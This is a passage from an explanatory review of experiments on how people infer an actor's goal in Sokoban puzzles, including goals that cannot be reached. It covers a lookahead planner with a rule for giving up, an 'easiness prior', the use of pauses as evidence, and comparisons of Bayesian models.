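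The unsolvable goals did not stand out. The researchers started with maps that had two solvable goals, then moved one goal to an unsolvable square that was either next to it or similar in other ways, such as being the same distance from the start. A small shift can make a Sokoban goal impossible. If a box stands against an unbroken wall, for example, the worker can slide it along the wall but cannot get behind it to push it away, so a target beside the wall may be easy to reach while one a square farther out is impossible.

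In the second part, each map showed two possible goals, A and B, and participants rated which one the actor was pursuing. The six-point scale ran from "very confident A" to "very confident B", and the researchers converted the answers to probabilities of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 for goal A. If three people were very confident of A and two were slightly confident of B, the average would be 0.76. The scale had no midpoint, so people with no opinion had to lean one way.

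There were 69 of these trials, in random order. In 20, participants saw only the map. In 40, they saw the actor make three moves. In the remaining nine, the actor pressed the button to declare the puzzle unsolvable. These nine were fillers. The researchers included them to remind participants that the actor's goal might be impossible, and did not analyse the answers.

The 40 trials with moves formed 20 pairs. The first two moves were forced, unless the worker turned back, and the third was the first real choice. The two trials in a pair differed only in that third move, which the researchers call the key step. They used three types of map:

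- On action maps, the worker went a different way at the key step in each trial of the pair.
- On easy-goal maps, one goal was easy and the other was either hard or impossible. The worker made the same move in both trials, but paused for longer before it in one of them.
- On competing-path maps, one goal had a single good route and the other had two. Again, only the length of the pause changed.

These observers were unusually well informed, since many observers have never tried what the actor is trying.

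### Fifteen steps

Participants took an average of 15.23 steps on the unsolvable puzzles before declaring that there was no solution. A minority declared this before making any move. Most people therefore behaved like online planners, and a few like offline planners.

The average includes the people who never moved, so the others averaged more than 15 steps. For example, if one person in five had pressed the button at once, the rest would have averaged about 19.

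Even so, people did not try everything. The hardest solvable goal in the study took 26 steps, and many participants gave up after fewer. Some probably worked out by looking ahead that the goal was impossible. Others may have given up without being sure, since participants pressed the same button whether they thought the goal was impossible or had just had enough.

In *Giving up problem solving*, Payne and Duggan (2011) told people accurately how likely a problem was to have a solution, then gave them unsolvable problems about measuring water with jars. People kept trying for longer when they had been told a solution was more likely, and when the problem had more possible states to explore. The figure of 15 steps comes from a setting in which more than a third of the puzzles were unsolvable and people could press a button to stop trying, so someone at an office door that had opened every previous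 morning would probably try for longer.

The people who pressed the button immediately may not all have understood why the puzzle was impossible. In an experiment from Lauterman and Ackerman's *Initial judgment of solvability* (2023), people had up to four seconds to judge whether a visual pattern problem was solvable. They tended to call difficult problems unsolvable and easy ones solvable, whether or not they were, and later spent longer on those they had first judged solvable. In the paper's experiments, how readily participants called a problem solvable also depended on the share of solvable problems the researchers had told them to expect, although the true share was always half.

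Some of the Sokoban players who never moved may have noticed a box they could not get away from a wall, while others may have just thought the puzzle looked hard. A useful check would be how often the same people pressed the button immediately on solvable puzzles.

### A planner that can give up

Zhang and colleagues used a program called the adaptive lookahead planner to model what people do before they give up. It searches a tree of possible moves and their consequences. According to *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026), tree search is now the main way of modelling human planning. An earlier version of the planner comes from *Comparing AI Planning Algorithms with Humans on the Tower of London Task* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky), which uses a puzzle about moving balls between pegs.

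Before each move, the planner builds a tree that starts from the current position. It repeatedly picks a promising position in the tree and adds the positions that could follow it, with an estimate of the remaining cost from each. It then averages these estimates back through the tree to get a cost for each move it could make now. After each of these expansions, it stops thinking with probability:

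P(stop) = n / (n + I γ exp(−n / I))

I = v₁ / ((1 + β) v₂ − v₁)

Here n is the number of expansions so far, and v₁ and v₂ are the estimated costs of the best and second-best moves. A larger γ makes the planner search longer, and β prevents division by zero when v₁ and v₂ are equal. I is large when v₁ and v₂ are close, so the planner searches longer than it does when one move is clearly better.

In 2023, the researchers set γ to 10,000 and β to 0.2. Suppose the best move has an estimated cost of 4 and the next best has an estimated cost of 12. I is then about 0.38, and if the estimates stay the same, the planner will most likely stop after three expansions. If both moves have an estimated cost of 10, I is 5, and the planner has an even chance of still searching after about 28 expansions. When it stops, it picks a move, favouring the better ones, carries it out and starts again from the new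 position.

This rule only ends the search before a single move. On an unsolvable puzzle, the planner would keep searching and moving forever, so it needs a separate rule for giving up. *Planning and Goal Recognition in Humans and Machines* (Zhang, 2024) describes that rule in full. The planner keeps a list of every position that has appeared in its trees, including those it searched but never reached. After each move, if its latest tree contains a position that is not on the list, the planner resets a counter to zero. Otherwise, it increases the counter by the number of expansions it just made. When the counter reaches a fixed limit, the planner classifies the puzzle as unsolvable.

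Suppose the limit is 50. The planner uses 20 expansions on its first move and finds many new positions, then uses 12 on its second and finds two more, so the counter is still at zero. Its next three moves take 20, 18 and 15 expansions and find no new positions. The counter rises to 20, 38 and then 53, and the planner gives up after five moves.

Running out of new positions does not prove that a puzzle is impossible. The planner could stop on a solvable puzzle if its search kept returning to positions it had already reached. It can also continue long after a person would have stopped. Someone who sees that the box cannot leave the wall can rule out every solution at once, but the planner must keep checking individual positions. Two positions count as different even if only the worker has moved, so a large empty floor gives the planner many new positions to check in which the box is no closer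 to its goal.

Like the bounded planner in the gem studies, this planner can still be more likely to make some moves than others when the goal is unreachable. An observer can estimate these likelihoods by running the planner with that goal many times and counting how often it makes each move.

### How closely the planner matches people

| What the researchers measured | People | Planner |
|---|---|---|
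| Choices on action maps that matched the expected move | 88% | 82% |
| Thinking time for the easy goal on easy-goal maps | 2.84 s | 1.41 s |
| Thinking time for the harder goal on the same maps | 7.75 s | 8.24 s |
| Thinking time for a goal with one good route | 5.94 s | 5.68 s |
| Thinking time for a goal with two good routes | 6.83 s | 7.04 s |
| Steps before declaring a puzzle unsolvable | 15.23 | 35.78 |

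The planner's thinking times are close to people's partly because the researchers converted its expansions into seconds in a way that made the two totals equal. Better evidence of a match is that the planner, like people, takes longer on the harder goals and on the goals with two routes, although the second effect is less than a second in people.

The planner takes more than twice as many steps as people do before giving up. It is better at predicting which impossible puzzles people persist with longest, with a correlation of 0.65 between its step counts and theirs. But this correlation comes from only nine puzzles, and a standard calculation puts the true value anywhere between about zero and 0.92.

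Zhang and colleagues suggest that people took fewer steps than the planner because they lack patience in online experiments, and because the planner does not capture the minority who see, before moving, that a puzzle is impossible. The second reason cannot explain the whole difference. For everyone else to have matched the planner's average of 35.78 steps, about 57% of attempts would have had to end without a move, which is more than a minority. The people who did move must also have given up sooner than the planner.

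People who gave up early may have been sensible rather than impatient. In Payne and Duggan's experiments, people weighed the chance of success against the effort a solution would probably take. The planner accounts for a puzzle's size, because it takes longer to run out of positions in a larger puzzle, and this may be why it tends to persist on the same puzzles as people. But its limit stays the same however many puzzles have turned out to be unsolvable. People also don't always quit quickly. *When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go* reports an experiment in which 3,632 participants were more likely to stick with a poor option than the best strategy would have been. The comparison is loose because they were choosing between options rather than solving puzzles.

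Some of the steps people take in an unsolvable puzzle may be exploration for its own sake, so the number of steps may not measure only effort towards the goal. In *What makes people think a puzzle is fun to solve?*, Chu, Zheng and Fan gave 250 people Sokoban puzzles with three boxes and asked half of them to rate how much they enjoyed each one. When people failed to solve a puzzle, those who had made more moves tended to enjoy it more.

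### What a pause reveals

An actor's thinking time could help an observer when the moves are uninformative. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2023), in *Goal Recognition with Timing Information*, tested this with 50 people, who first solved 24 one-box Sokoban puzzles. The puzzles used six maps with four possible goals each, two easy and two hard. The researchers measured difficulty by the number of positions the search method A* examined.

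Some of the hard goals were unreachable, including both of those on one map. A* can still give an unreachable goal a difficulty score, because a small puzzle has a limited number of positions and the search runs out of them.

The first move was forced in every puzzle, so it gave no information about the goal, but how long people thought before making it was informative. The researchers ranked the four goals on each map by this thinking time, and no goal was more than one place away in the planner's ranking. They then used an algorithm to guess people's goals from their thinking times. It ranked the true goal 1.75 on average, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives 2.5.

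The algorithm treats the actions and the thinking times as separate evidence. For a single move, it estimates the likelihood of a thinking time t as:

P(t | g) ∝ exp(−|t*(g) − t|)

Here t*(g) is the time we would expect the planner to take if it had goal g, converted to the same scale as t. Suppose the planner would take 1 second for an easy goal and 4 seconds for a hard one, and the goals are equally likely beforehand. A pause of 3 seconds is 2 seconds too long for the easy goal and 1 second too short for the hard one, so the hard goal has a probability of 73%. If the pause is half a second, the easy goal has a probability of 95%.

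Using pauses to infer a goal only works if the model of thinking time is good. In a separate test on ten standard collections of recognition problems, the researchers used the planner to generate the thinking times. They scored an algorithm on a scale where lower is better and random guessing scores 10. Using the pauses improved its score from 6.06 to 3.76 when it included a model of how the planner worked, but worsened it to 7.48 when it used a cruder estimate of thinking time.

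The same 50 people then judged 13 pairs of short sequences. In each sequence, an actor made three moves on a map with an easy goal and a hard one. The first two moves were forced and took a tenth of a second each. Before the third, the actor paused for half a second in one sequence of each pair and 3 seconds in the other. People chose the hard goal more often after the long pause, as the algorithm did, and the difference was statistically significant.

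People still favoured the easy goal after the long pause, whereas the algorithm switched to the hard one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people think a 3-second pause on an easy puzzle is more likely than the algorithm calculates. People know that others get distracted or need a moment to take in a map, but the algorithm doesn't account for this.

Another possibility is that people expected the easy goal from the start, whereas the algorithm gave both goals the same prior. In the example above, the 3-second pause favours the hard goal by odds of about 2.7 to 1. An observer who initially thought the easy goal three times as likely would still consider it slightly more likely after the pause, at 52%. The 2023 study cannot separate these explanations because it collected no judgements before the actor moved.

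### Still trying at the third move

The planner gives a reason for the guard's inference about the locked conference room, which the food-truck model could not explain. The person will stop and think if no action stands out as the best way in. But someone with a difficult, achievable goal will also stop and think. A pause can therefore suggest that the person wants to get into the room without showing whether they can, or whether they have realised that they cannot.

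The first few moves are ambiguous in the same way. In the 2024 judgement task, observers saw only three moves, while the people given the unsolvable puzzles made about 15 on average before giving up. Most of them must have started much as they would have on a solvable puzzle, so an actor who is still going after three moves could easily have an impossible goal.

Seeing the actor set off is only weak evidence against an impossible goal, because most people with such a goal set off too. Suppose a fifth of people with an impossible goal would press the button at once, and everyone with a solvable goal would set off. If an observer initially gives the impossible goal a probability of 40%, seeing the actor set off lowers it only to 35%.

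## Judging the goal before the actor has moved

The example above assumed that an observer gives the impossible goal a 40% chance before the actor moves. Zhang and colleagues measured this starting probability in the 20 trials of the 2024 study where participants saw only the map. Before collecting any data, they had registered a prediction that people would favour an achievable goal over an impossible one.

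Before the actor moved, people slightly favoured the goal that could be achieved. On maps where only one goal was solvable, 61.16% of responses favoured it. Converted to probabilities, the ratings for that goal averaged 0.59, where 0.5 would mean no preference. That is odds of about 1.4 to 1, so a single action twice as likely under the impossible goal as under the solvable one would outweigh the preference.

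Some of the 61% of responses favouring the solvable goal may not reflect a real preference, because even people with no opinion had to pick a side. If those people picked at random, 61% could result from 22% of responses reflecting a real preference for the solvable goal and 78% reflecting none. The average takes confidence into account. If everyone had been only slightly confident, a split of 61 to 39 would have produced an average of 0.52, so some of those who favoured the solvable goal must have been fairly or very confident.

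### Differences between the maps

The preference varied with the type of map.

| Type of map | How the two goals differ | Average rating before any move |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Mainly in whether they are solvable | 0.56 for the solvable goal |
| Competing-path | In the number of good routes, and sometimes in solvability | 0.57 for the solvable goal |
| Easy-goal | One is easy and the other is hard or impossible | 0.69 for the easy goal |

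The action maps are the cleanest test of solvability because the goals differ in little else. Participants leaned towards the solvable goal, but most were only slightly confident. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people see solvability as relevant but not as strong enough evidence to determine the actor's goal.

On the competing-path maps, only 54.74% of responses favoured the solvable goal, yet its average rating was slightly higher than on the action maps. This is because people who chose the impossible goal tended to be unsure, while those who chose the solvable one were more evenly spread across the scale. If everyone who chose the impossible goal had been only slightly confident, the rest would have given the solvable goal an average of 0.71. The number of routes seems to have made no difference at this stage, since the goal with a single good route averaged about 0.5 across these maps.

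To check that the overall preference was not due to chance, the researchers compared two regression models of the ratings. The simpler model allowed only for differences between participants and between maps. The other added whether each goal was solvable, along with the interaction between the two. This fuller model fitted significantly better (χ²(3) = 44.185, p < 0.001). It also had a lower, and therefore better, score on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra terms (6741.3 compared with 6762.8).

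The 95% confidence intervals for the coefficients were −0.05 to −0.02 for the solvability of goal A and 0.02 to 0.05 for that of goal B. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people favour a goal more when it is solvable. The signs of the coefficients support this only if the ratings measure confidence in goal B, as Zhang codes them in the thesis, but the paper states that they measure confidence in goal A. The researchers coded a solvable goal as 1 and an unsolvable one as −1, so making a goal solvable changes the rating by twice the coefficient, or 0.04 to 0.10. At the midpoints of the intervals, changing the solvable goal from A to B would move a rating from about 0.43 to 0.57.

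Neither regression model controlled for how hard the solvable goals were. If people prefer easy goals, some of that preference could show up as an effect of solvability.

### When the other goal is merely hard

On the easy-goal maps, the solvable goal is also the easier one, so people could favour it without considering whether the other goal has a solution. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared pairs of maps that differed only in whether the other goal was hard or impossible. Participants favoured the easy goal on both, and whether the other goal was solvable made no significant difference.

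If people discount an impossible goal no more than a hard one, the main result may not be a response to impossibility itself. Zhang and colleagues propose that an unsolvable goal may be an extreme case of a difficult one, and Zhang suggests in the thesis that the preference for solvable goals may be part of a general preference for easier ones.

### The easiness prior

To test this idea, Zhang and colleagues wrote a formula called the easiness prior, which starts by giving each goal g a difficulty score:

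s(g) = 5 + min(26, length of the shortest solution)

The 5 represents the basic effort of taking in the map and finding the worker and the goals. The 26 is the number of steps in the longest of the shortest solutions in the experiment. An unsolvable goal has no solution, so the formula treats it as if it needed 26 steps, which gives it a score of 31. Each goal's prior is then the other goal's share of the total difficulty:

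P(A) = s(B) / (s(A) + s(B))

P(B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A goal with half the difficulty score of its rival is therefore twice as probable.

| Goal A | Goal B | Scores | P(A) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | Impossible | 11 and 31 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 15 steps | Impossible | 20 and 31 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 26 steps | Impossible | 31 and 31 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Impossible | Impossible | 31 and 31 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
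| 1 step | Impossible | 6 and 31 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The last row is the most extreme case. A solvable goal that the actor has not yet reached needs at least one step, so its score is at least 6. The impossible goal's prior therefore cannot fall below 6/37, or about 16%. Unlike many recognition programs, the easiness prior never rules out an impossible goal.

The constant 5 weakens the preference. Without it, a 6-step goal would have a probability of 0.81 instead of 0.74 against an impossible one, and a 1-step goal would have 0.96. A much larger constant would push every prior towards 0.5, because differences in solution length would hardly affect the scores.

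The formula may also explain why solvability seemed to matter on the action maps but not on the easy-goal maps. If a map has two 15-step goals, each starts with a prior of 0.50, and making one impossible raises the other to 0.61. If the goals instead take 6 and 20 steps, the easy goal already has a prior of 0.69, and making the hard one impossible raises it only to 0.74. A hard goal is already close to the cap, so making it impossible lowers its probability only slightly. Solvability may therefore have had an effect on the easy-goal maps that was too small to detect.

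### How much the fit shows

Across the 20 maps, the formula's predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.96). The interval assumes that the maps are independent, but they were not entirely independent, because the researchers made several by moving a goal on an existing map.

Some of the correlation probably comes from broad differences between the types of map. Ratings for the easy goals averaged 0.69, while those on the other maps were closer to 0.5. A formula that predicted only this difference would correlate fairly well with the ratings. The food-truck model had a similar weakness, since it predicted differences between types of scenario far better than differences within them.

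The researchers' registered plan mentions a "solvability weighted prior" but not an easiness prior, so they probably devised the easiness formula after seeing that difficulty might explain the ratings. That is a reasonable way to develop a hypothesis, but it gives the formula an advantage when it is tested on the same ratings. Ratings collected on new maps would provide a fairer test.

The researchers assumed the cap of 26 and did not measure how people think of impossible goals. The cap is the length of the hardest solvable puzzle they chose to include. If they had included a 50-step puzzle, the same rule would have given an impossible goal a score of 55, and the prior for a 6-step goal against an impossible one would have risen from 0.74 to 0.83. With no cap, an impossible goal would have an infinite score and a prior of zero.

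The ratings limit how high the cap can be. No solvable goal in the study scored more than 31, so a cap of 50 would give every solvable goal a prior of at least 0.64 against an impossible one, and a cap of 100 would give it at least 0.77. The average ratings were 0.56 on the action maps and 0.57 on the competing-path maps. If the constant stays at 5, an average of 0.56 rules out any cap above about 34, even if every solvable goal on the action maps took the full 26 steps. The ratings therefore support a mild discount for impossible goals, but they do not show that people think of such goals as 26 steps long.

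### Whether solution length measures difficulty

The formula also assumes that a puzzle with a longer solution is harder, which is only partly true of Sokoban. In *Difficulty Rating of Sokoban Puzzle*, Jarušek and Pelánek (2010) used a website to collect 785 hours of play on 35 puzzles. Every puzzle had four boxes and a similar layout, but the median time to solve one ranged from about a minute to almost an hour. The correlation between these times and the length of the shortest solution was only 0.30, or 0.47 by rank.

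Counting only the moves that take a box further from its target worked better, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.69. People find such moves hard because they seem to go in the wrong direction. The number of times a solver had to switch between two groups of boxes was also a good measure, correlating at 0.63 with the times and 0.82 with their ranking. In one pair of puzzles, players took a median of about three minutes on the puzzle they could split into two nearly separate tasks and almost 54 minutes on the other.

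Solution length may be a better guide to difficulty in Zhang and colleagues' puzzles, which had only one box, so players never had to switch between boxes. But a one-box puzzle can still require pushing the box away from the goal. A short solution with such a push might seem harder than a longer, more direct one, and the easiness prior would then wrongly rank the short one as easier.

The difficulty that matters for a prior is the observer's estimate, which may depend on more than the map. Chu and colleagues showed people pairs of Sokoban puzzles, each for at least ten seconds, and asked some of them which seemed more difficult at first glance and others which seemed more enjoyable. Different groups of participants agreed only modestly, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.56. Their choices also did not track how often players on a puzzle website had completed each puzzle, even after participants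 had practised on other puzzles.

People judged difficulty much better after attempting a puzzle. Their average ratings then agreed well between groups (0.82), and they rated puzzles harder when fewer players on the website had completed them. Participants in the 2024 study had tried puzzles on the same maps, so their sense of difficulty may have come partly from memory. Someone seeing the maps for the first time might judge much less accurately which goal was easier, and their priors might then follow the formula less closely.

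Zhang acknowledges that this stretches the usual meaning of a prior. Psychologists normally use the word for beliefs people hold without reasoning their way to them, but Zhang uses it for anything an observer can infer without watching the actor. Working out that a goal has a 15-step solution, or none, can take considerable thought. A guard with only a moment to look at the camera feed may not have this kind of prior.

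### How the setting may have weakened the preference

Participants had more reason than usual to consider impossible goals. They had just attempted unsolvable puzzles, and the filler trials reminded them that the actor might face one too. Outside the laboratory, people mostly choose their own goals and seldom choose ones they know to be impossible. In the experiment, the researchers assigned goals to participants whether or not the goals had solutions. Anyone who thought of the actor as another participant therefore had little reason to favour the solvable goal, so the preference for solvable goals may be stronger in everyday life.

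The mix of puzzles might explain the size of the preference. Participants attempted 23 puzzles, of which 14 (61%) were solvable, and 61% of responses favoured the solvable goal. Someone who guessed in proportion to what they had seen would produce this figure. The match may be a coincidence, because the share was lower on the competing-path maps and people who relied only on this proportion would not have favoured easy goals over hard ones. Changing the number of unsolvable puzzles in the first part of the experiment would show whether the mix affects the ratings, just as expectations affected judgements of solvability in Lauterman and Ackerman's experiments.

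Participants may also have misjudged which goals were solvable. People who don't realise that a goal is impossible have no reason to discount it, so including their ratings makes the average preference weaker than it is among people who do realise. Suppose those who don't realise rate both goals 0.5. If half of the ratings on the action maps came from people who knew that one goal was impossible, their average for the solvable goal would have to be 0.62 to produce the overall figure of 0.56. If only a quarter did, it would have to be 0.74.

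There is some evidence that Sokoban players are good at recognising hopeless positions. In Jarušek and Pelánek's puzzles, 74% of the possible positions were dead ends, but players spent only about 15% of their time in them. Players avoided most dead ends, and when they did get stuck, they usually noticed fairly quickly and started again. However, they had made the puzzle unsolvable with their own push and could look back at what had changed. In the 2024 study, the goals were impossible from the start, and most participants set off towards them before giving up, so few can have recognised immediately that the goals were impossible.

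Some participants may have remembered the impossible goal from the first part of the experiment. But a participant who had pressed the button out of frustration would remember only failing to solve the puzzle, and so would think the goal was very hard rather than impossible. The similar ratings for hard and impossible goals could therefore come from people who couldn't tell them apart, even if people who can tell them apart treat them differently.

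### Whether impossible means very hard

An impossible goal can take less effort than a hard one, because the actor can give up. People in the study spent about 15 steps on an unsolvable puzzle, while the hardest solvable one needed at least 26. If the formula used 15 steps for an impossible goal and left the solvable goals unchanged, it would give the impossible goal a prior of 0.56 when the alternative takes 20 steps. Observers who expect actors to avoid effort, and consider nothing else, might therefore favour some impossible goals over hard, achievable ones instead of treating impossibility as extreme difficulty.

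Preferring 15 steps of work on an unsolvable puzzle to 20 steps on a solvable one would be strange, because only the solvable puzzle can lead to success. An actor who wants to succeed therefore has a reason to avoid a goal they know is impossible, and that reason does not apply to a goal that is only hard. The easiness prior has no separate term for the chance of success, so it makes impossible goals unattractive only by assigning them the largest amount of effort in the experiment.

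An actor who has not yet discovered that a goal is impossible may see no difference between it and an achievable one, and would then choose between them based on how hard each looked. An observer who expects this would be right to treat an impossible goal like a hard one, even if they know it has no solution. The ratings do not show whether participants reasoned this way or failed to notice that the goal was impossible.

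A direct test would pair an impossible goal with a solvable one that takes at least 26 steps, and tell observers which is which. The easiness prior gives two such goals equal probability, so if observers favoured the solvable one, they would be responding to impossibility itself. Telling a second group that the actor does not know which goal can be reached would show whether this preference depends on what observers think the actor knows.

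## Judging the goal after a move or a pause

In the 2024 study, 40 trials showed the actor's behaviour, and in these a single informative step was enough to reverse people's slight preference for the achievable goal. The registered plan, which Zhang reproduces in the thesis, contained the predictions that a move could dominate people's judgements even when one goal was impossible, and that thinking time would also matter, but less.

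| Type of map | Goal rated | Average rating before any move | Average rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The solvable goal | 0.56 | 0.81 if the actor headed for it, 0.24 if the actor headed for the impossible goal |
| Easy-goal | The easy goal | 0.69 | 0.86 after a short pause, 0.75 after a long one |
| Competing-path | The goal with one good route | 0.50 | 0.58 after a short pause, 0.56 after a long one |

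### A step towards an impossible goal

On the action maps, the actor made two moves that revealed nothing and then turned towards one of the goals. Average confidence in the impossible goal rose from 0.44 to 0.76 when the actor turned towards it, and confidence in the solvable goal rose from 0.56 to 0.81 when the actor turned towards that one. People therefore found a step towards an impossible goal almost as convincing as a step towards a solvable one.

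It was reasonable to infer from a step towards an impossible goal that the actor had that goal. When the same participants tried the puzzles themselves, most of those with an impossible goal set off towards it. An observer who remembered doing so would expect the actor to do the same. Some participants may not have noticed that the goal was impossible, so they would have had no reason to treat a step towards it differently from a step towards a possible goal.

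### What a pause adds

Zhang and colleagues found that on the easy-goal maps, where only the pause before the third move varied, people were less confident in the easy goal after the long pause than after the short one. This was true whether the other goal was hard or impossible.

However, even the long pause left people more confident in the easy goal than they had been before seeing anything, probably because of the move itself. The researchers had designed these maps to make moves uninformative, but found that moves still gave some information about the goal. If the short and long pauses were equally strong evidence in opposite directions, the ratings imply that the moves multiplied the odds of the easy goal by about 1.9, and that the short pause multiplied those odds by about 1.4 while the long pause divided them by the same amount.

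The guard at the camera drew a stronger conclusion from the pause at the locked door than people in the experiment drew from the long pause, after which they gave the hard or impossible goal only a 25% chance. In the experiment, the actor's third move still suited the easy goal, whereas someone going to the lounge has no reason to stand at the conference room door. The experiment supports the direction of the guard's inference, but it does not show that a pause alone can lead people to judge an impossible goal the most likely.

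These ratings also help explain why people in the 2023 experiment still favoured the easy goal after a long pause but the algorithm did not. In 2024, people expected the easy goal from the start, by odds of about 2.2 to 1. An algorithm that starts with both goals at 50% will therefore switch to the hard goal too readily.

On the competing-path maps, a long pause could mean that the actor was choosing between two good routes. The length of the pause barely affected people's ratings, which rose slightly for the one-route goal after both short and long pauses. Observers lost little by ignoring the pause, because it was poor evidence on these maps. When participants solved the puzzles themselves, a second route added less than a second to a thinking time of about six seconds.

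### Which factors improve the fit

Zhang and colleagues tested the influence of each factor by fitting four regression models to the ratings for each type of map. All four allowed for differences between participants and between maps. The simplest had no other terms, and the other three added the solvability of the goals, the observed behaviour (the direction of the move or the length of the pause), or both.

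Adding terms to a model can only improve its fit, so the researchers compared the models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which includes a penalty for each extra term:

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of quantities the model estimates, n is the number of ratings, and L is the highest likelihood the model can give those ratings. A lower score is better. The published scores imply eight pairs of trials on action maps, or about 1,520 ratings, so each extra estimated quantity adds a penalty of 7.3 points for those maps. If two models are equally credible beforehand, a difference of d points favours the lower-scoring one by odds of roughly exp(d/2). A difference of 2 points means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a difference of 10 means about 150 to 1.

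| Terms in the model | Action | Easy-goal | Competing-path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 6252.6 | 2591.2 | 5463.8 |
| Solvability | 6272.5 | 2597.1 | 5439.5 |
| Observed behaviour | 4621.3 | 2552.4 | 5466.2 |
| Both factors | 4636.9 | 2558.3 | 5441.7 |

On the action maps, including the move lowers the score by more than 1,600 points. Also including solvability raises it by 15.6. Even without the penalty for extra terms, solvability would not improve the fit enough to meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

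On the easy-goal maps, including the pause lowers the score by 38.8, while including solvability again raises it, by 5.9. The easy goal always had a solution, so solvability adds only one term, which carries a penalty of 6.6 points. Knowing whether the other goal was solvable therefore improved the fit by less than one point. But the scores imply only four pairs of trials of this type, a small sample for comparing hard goals with impossible ones.

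The pattern is reversed on the competing-path maps. Solvability lowers the score by 24.3, while the pause raises it by 2.4, and the model with solvability alone is the best of the four. Whether the goal with two routes could be reached mattered most. Making it solvable reduced confidence in the other goal by 0.08 to 0.14. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may spend more time planning for a goal with two routes and so have more chance to notice if it is impossible.

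Moves affected the ratings more than pauses did. In the regressions, reversing the direction of the move changed the ratings by 0.60 to 0.64. Varying the length of the pause changed them by 0.08 to 0.14 on the easy-goal maps, and by no more than 0.06 on the competing-path maps.

### Fifteen models of the observer

The regressions show which factors matter, but not how people combine them. Zhang and colleagues therefore built 15 Bayesian models by pairing each of three priors with each of five likelihoods. The first prior is uniform, giving each goal a probability of 50%. The second, the easiness prior, favours goals with shorter solutions but never rules out an impossible one. The researchers derived the third from participants' own attempts at the puzzles.

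The likelihoods treat impossible goals differently. The offline likelihood uses Ramírez and Geffner's comparison of plan costs, which, as originally formulated, ranks solvable goals above impossible ones. This likelihood favours the only solvable goal even if the actor turns away from it. On the easy-goal and competing-path maps, where the moves were meant to be uninformative, it gives both goals equal weight.

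The online likelihood comes from the lookahead planner, which can set off towards an impossible goal before giving up. The researchers ran the planner 100 times for each goal and counted how often it made the same third move as the actor. For example, if 80 runs with the impossible goal and 20 with the solvable goal made that move, the likelihoods would be 0.8 and 0.2. To include the pause, the model multiplies this likelihood by the probability of the observed thinking time, using a normal distribution centred on the planner's average for that goal. A separate version of the model uses only the move.

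The researchers calculate the last two likelihoods, which they call empirical, in the same way, but use people's moves and thinking times instead of the planner's. Only one includes the pause. Most participants had moved towards the impossible goals before giving up, so these goals can have ordinary likelihoods here too.

If no run with goal B made the observed move, the model would give B a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single participant who judged the goal to be B would make the model's total score minus infinity, however well it predicted the other responses. To prevent this, the researchers added 0.025 to the model's value for each goal and rescaled the two values to sum to 1. A model that was certain of A would then give A a probability of 0.976 and B a probability of 0.024, instead of 1 and 0.

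Zhang reports each model's log-likelihood as an improvement on the model with a uniform prior and an offline likelihood. Higher scores are better.

| Prior | Offline | Online, move and pause | Online, move only | Empirical, move and pause | Empirical, move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 1443 | 1479 | 1516 | 1407 |
| Easiness | 52 | 1556 | 1586 | 1501 | 1514 |
| From puzzle solving | 54 | 1551 | 1582 | 1504 | 1505 |

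The best model combined the easiness prior with the online likelihood based only on the move. Its four-point lead over the version with the prior from puzzle solving is too small to mean much. The likelihood mattered far more than the prior. Replacing the offline likelihood with the best online one gained 1,534 points when the easiness prior was used, while replacing the uniform prior with the easiness prior gained only 107 when that online likelihood was used.

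If the scores cover the 3,800 ratings from trials with observed behaviour, the best model assigned each rating, on average, about 1.5 times the probability that the baseline did. The easiness prior contributed about 3% per rating. Zhang concludes that a uniform prior may still be practical for modelling such judgements, though not for a personal assistant that has to account for what its user usually wants.

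Including the pause slightly lowered the online models' scores. It improved predictions on the easy-goal maps but worsened them on the other two types, which is broadly consistent with the regressions.

The online likelihoods did about as well as the empirical ones, or better, even though the empirical ones came from participants' own behaviour. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the planner is a good model of people. The result may also reflect how cautiously people used the rating scale. On the action maps, participants chose the expected move 88% of the time and the planner chose it 82% of the time, while the average ratings were 0.76 and 0.81. A less decisive model would fit such ratings better even if it predicted people's moves slightly less well.

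### Why the offline models did so badly

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the offline models' low scores that participants assumed the actor was planning online. But the scores may be low mainly because of how the offline likelihood treats impossible goals.

When the actor headed for an impossible goal, people rated that goal 0.76 on average, while the offline model could give it as little as 0.024. If the researchers scored each rating as a probability, the offline model would score about 2.3 points lower per person on each such trial than a model that gave the goal 0.8. With 95 participants, seven such trials would account for a gap of about 1,500 points, and the eight pairs of action trials could include up to eight. The easy-goal maps can explain only about a tenth of the gap, because predicting 50% doesn't lower the score much when people's average ratings are 0.75 and 0.86.

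A different convention for impossible goals might have changed the result considerably. In the earlier grid example, the likelihood of a step towards a solvable goal was 0.88 and that of a step away was 0.12. If an offline model used those figures and assigned either step a likelihood of 0.5 under an impossible goal, it would give the impossible goal a probability of 0.81 after a step away from the solvable one, and the solvable goal a probability of 0.64 after a step towards it. Those predictions are much closer to people's averages of 0.76 and 0.81, although the model still assumes a planner that works out complete routes.

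The comparison is therefore good evidence that people do not rule out impossible goals, but weaker evidence that they imagine an actor who plans only a few steps ahead. It also does not show whether they imagine the actor planning at all, because none of the 15 models was a simple rule based on the direction of the move.

### Matching known plans

Participants had already played on the same maps, so they may have recognised the actor's moves from memory. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (Treger and Kaminka, 2021) proposes that people first compare what they see with plans they know and infer the goal from the plan that matches. If no known plan is close, they instead assume that the actor is efficient.

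The proposal came from an experiment by Berkovitz and Parush in which 30 people watched a robot arm move towards one of two objects equally far from it. Participants pressed a key as soon as they thought they knew which object the arm was heading for. Each person saw 14 paths in random order, seven to each object, ranging from a straight line to a wide curve.

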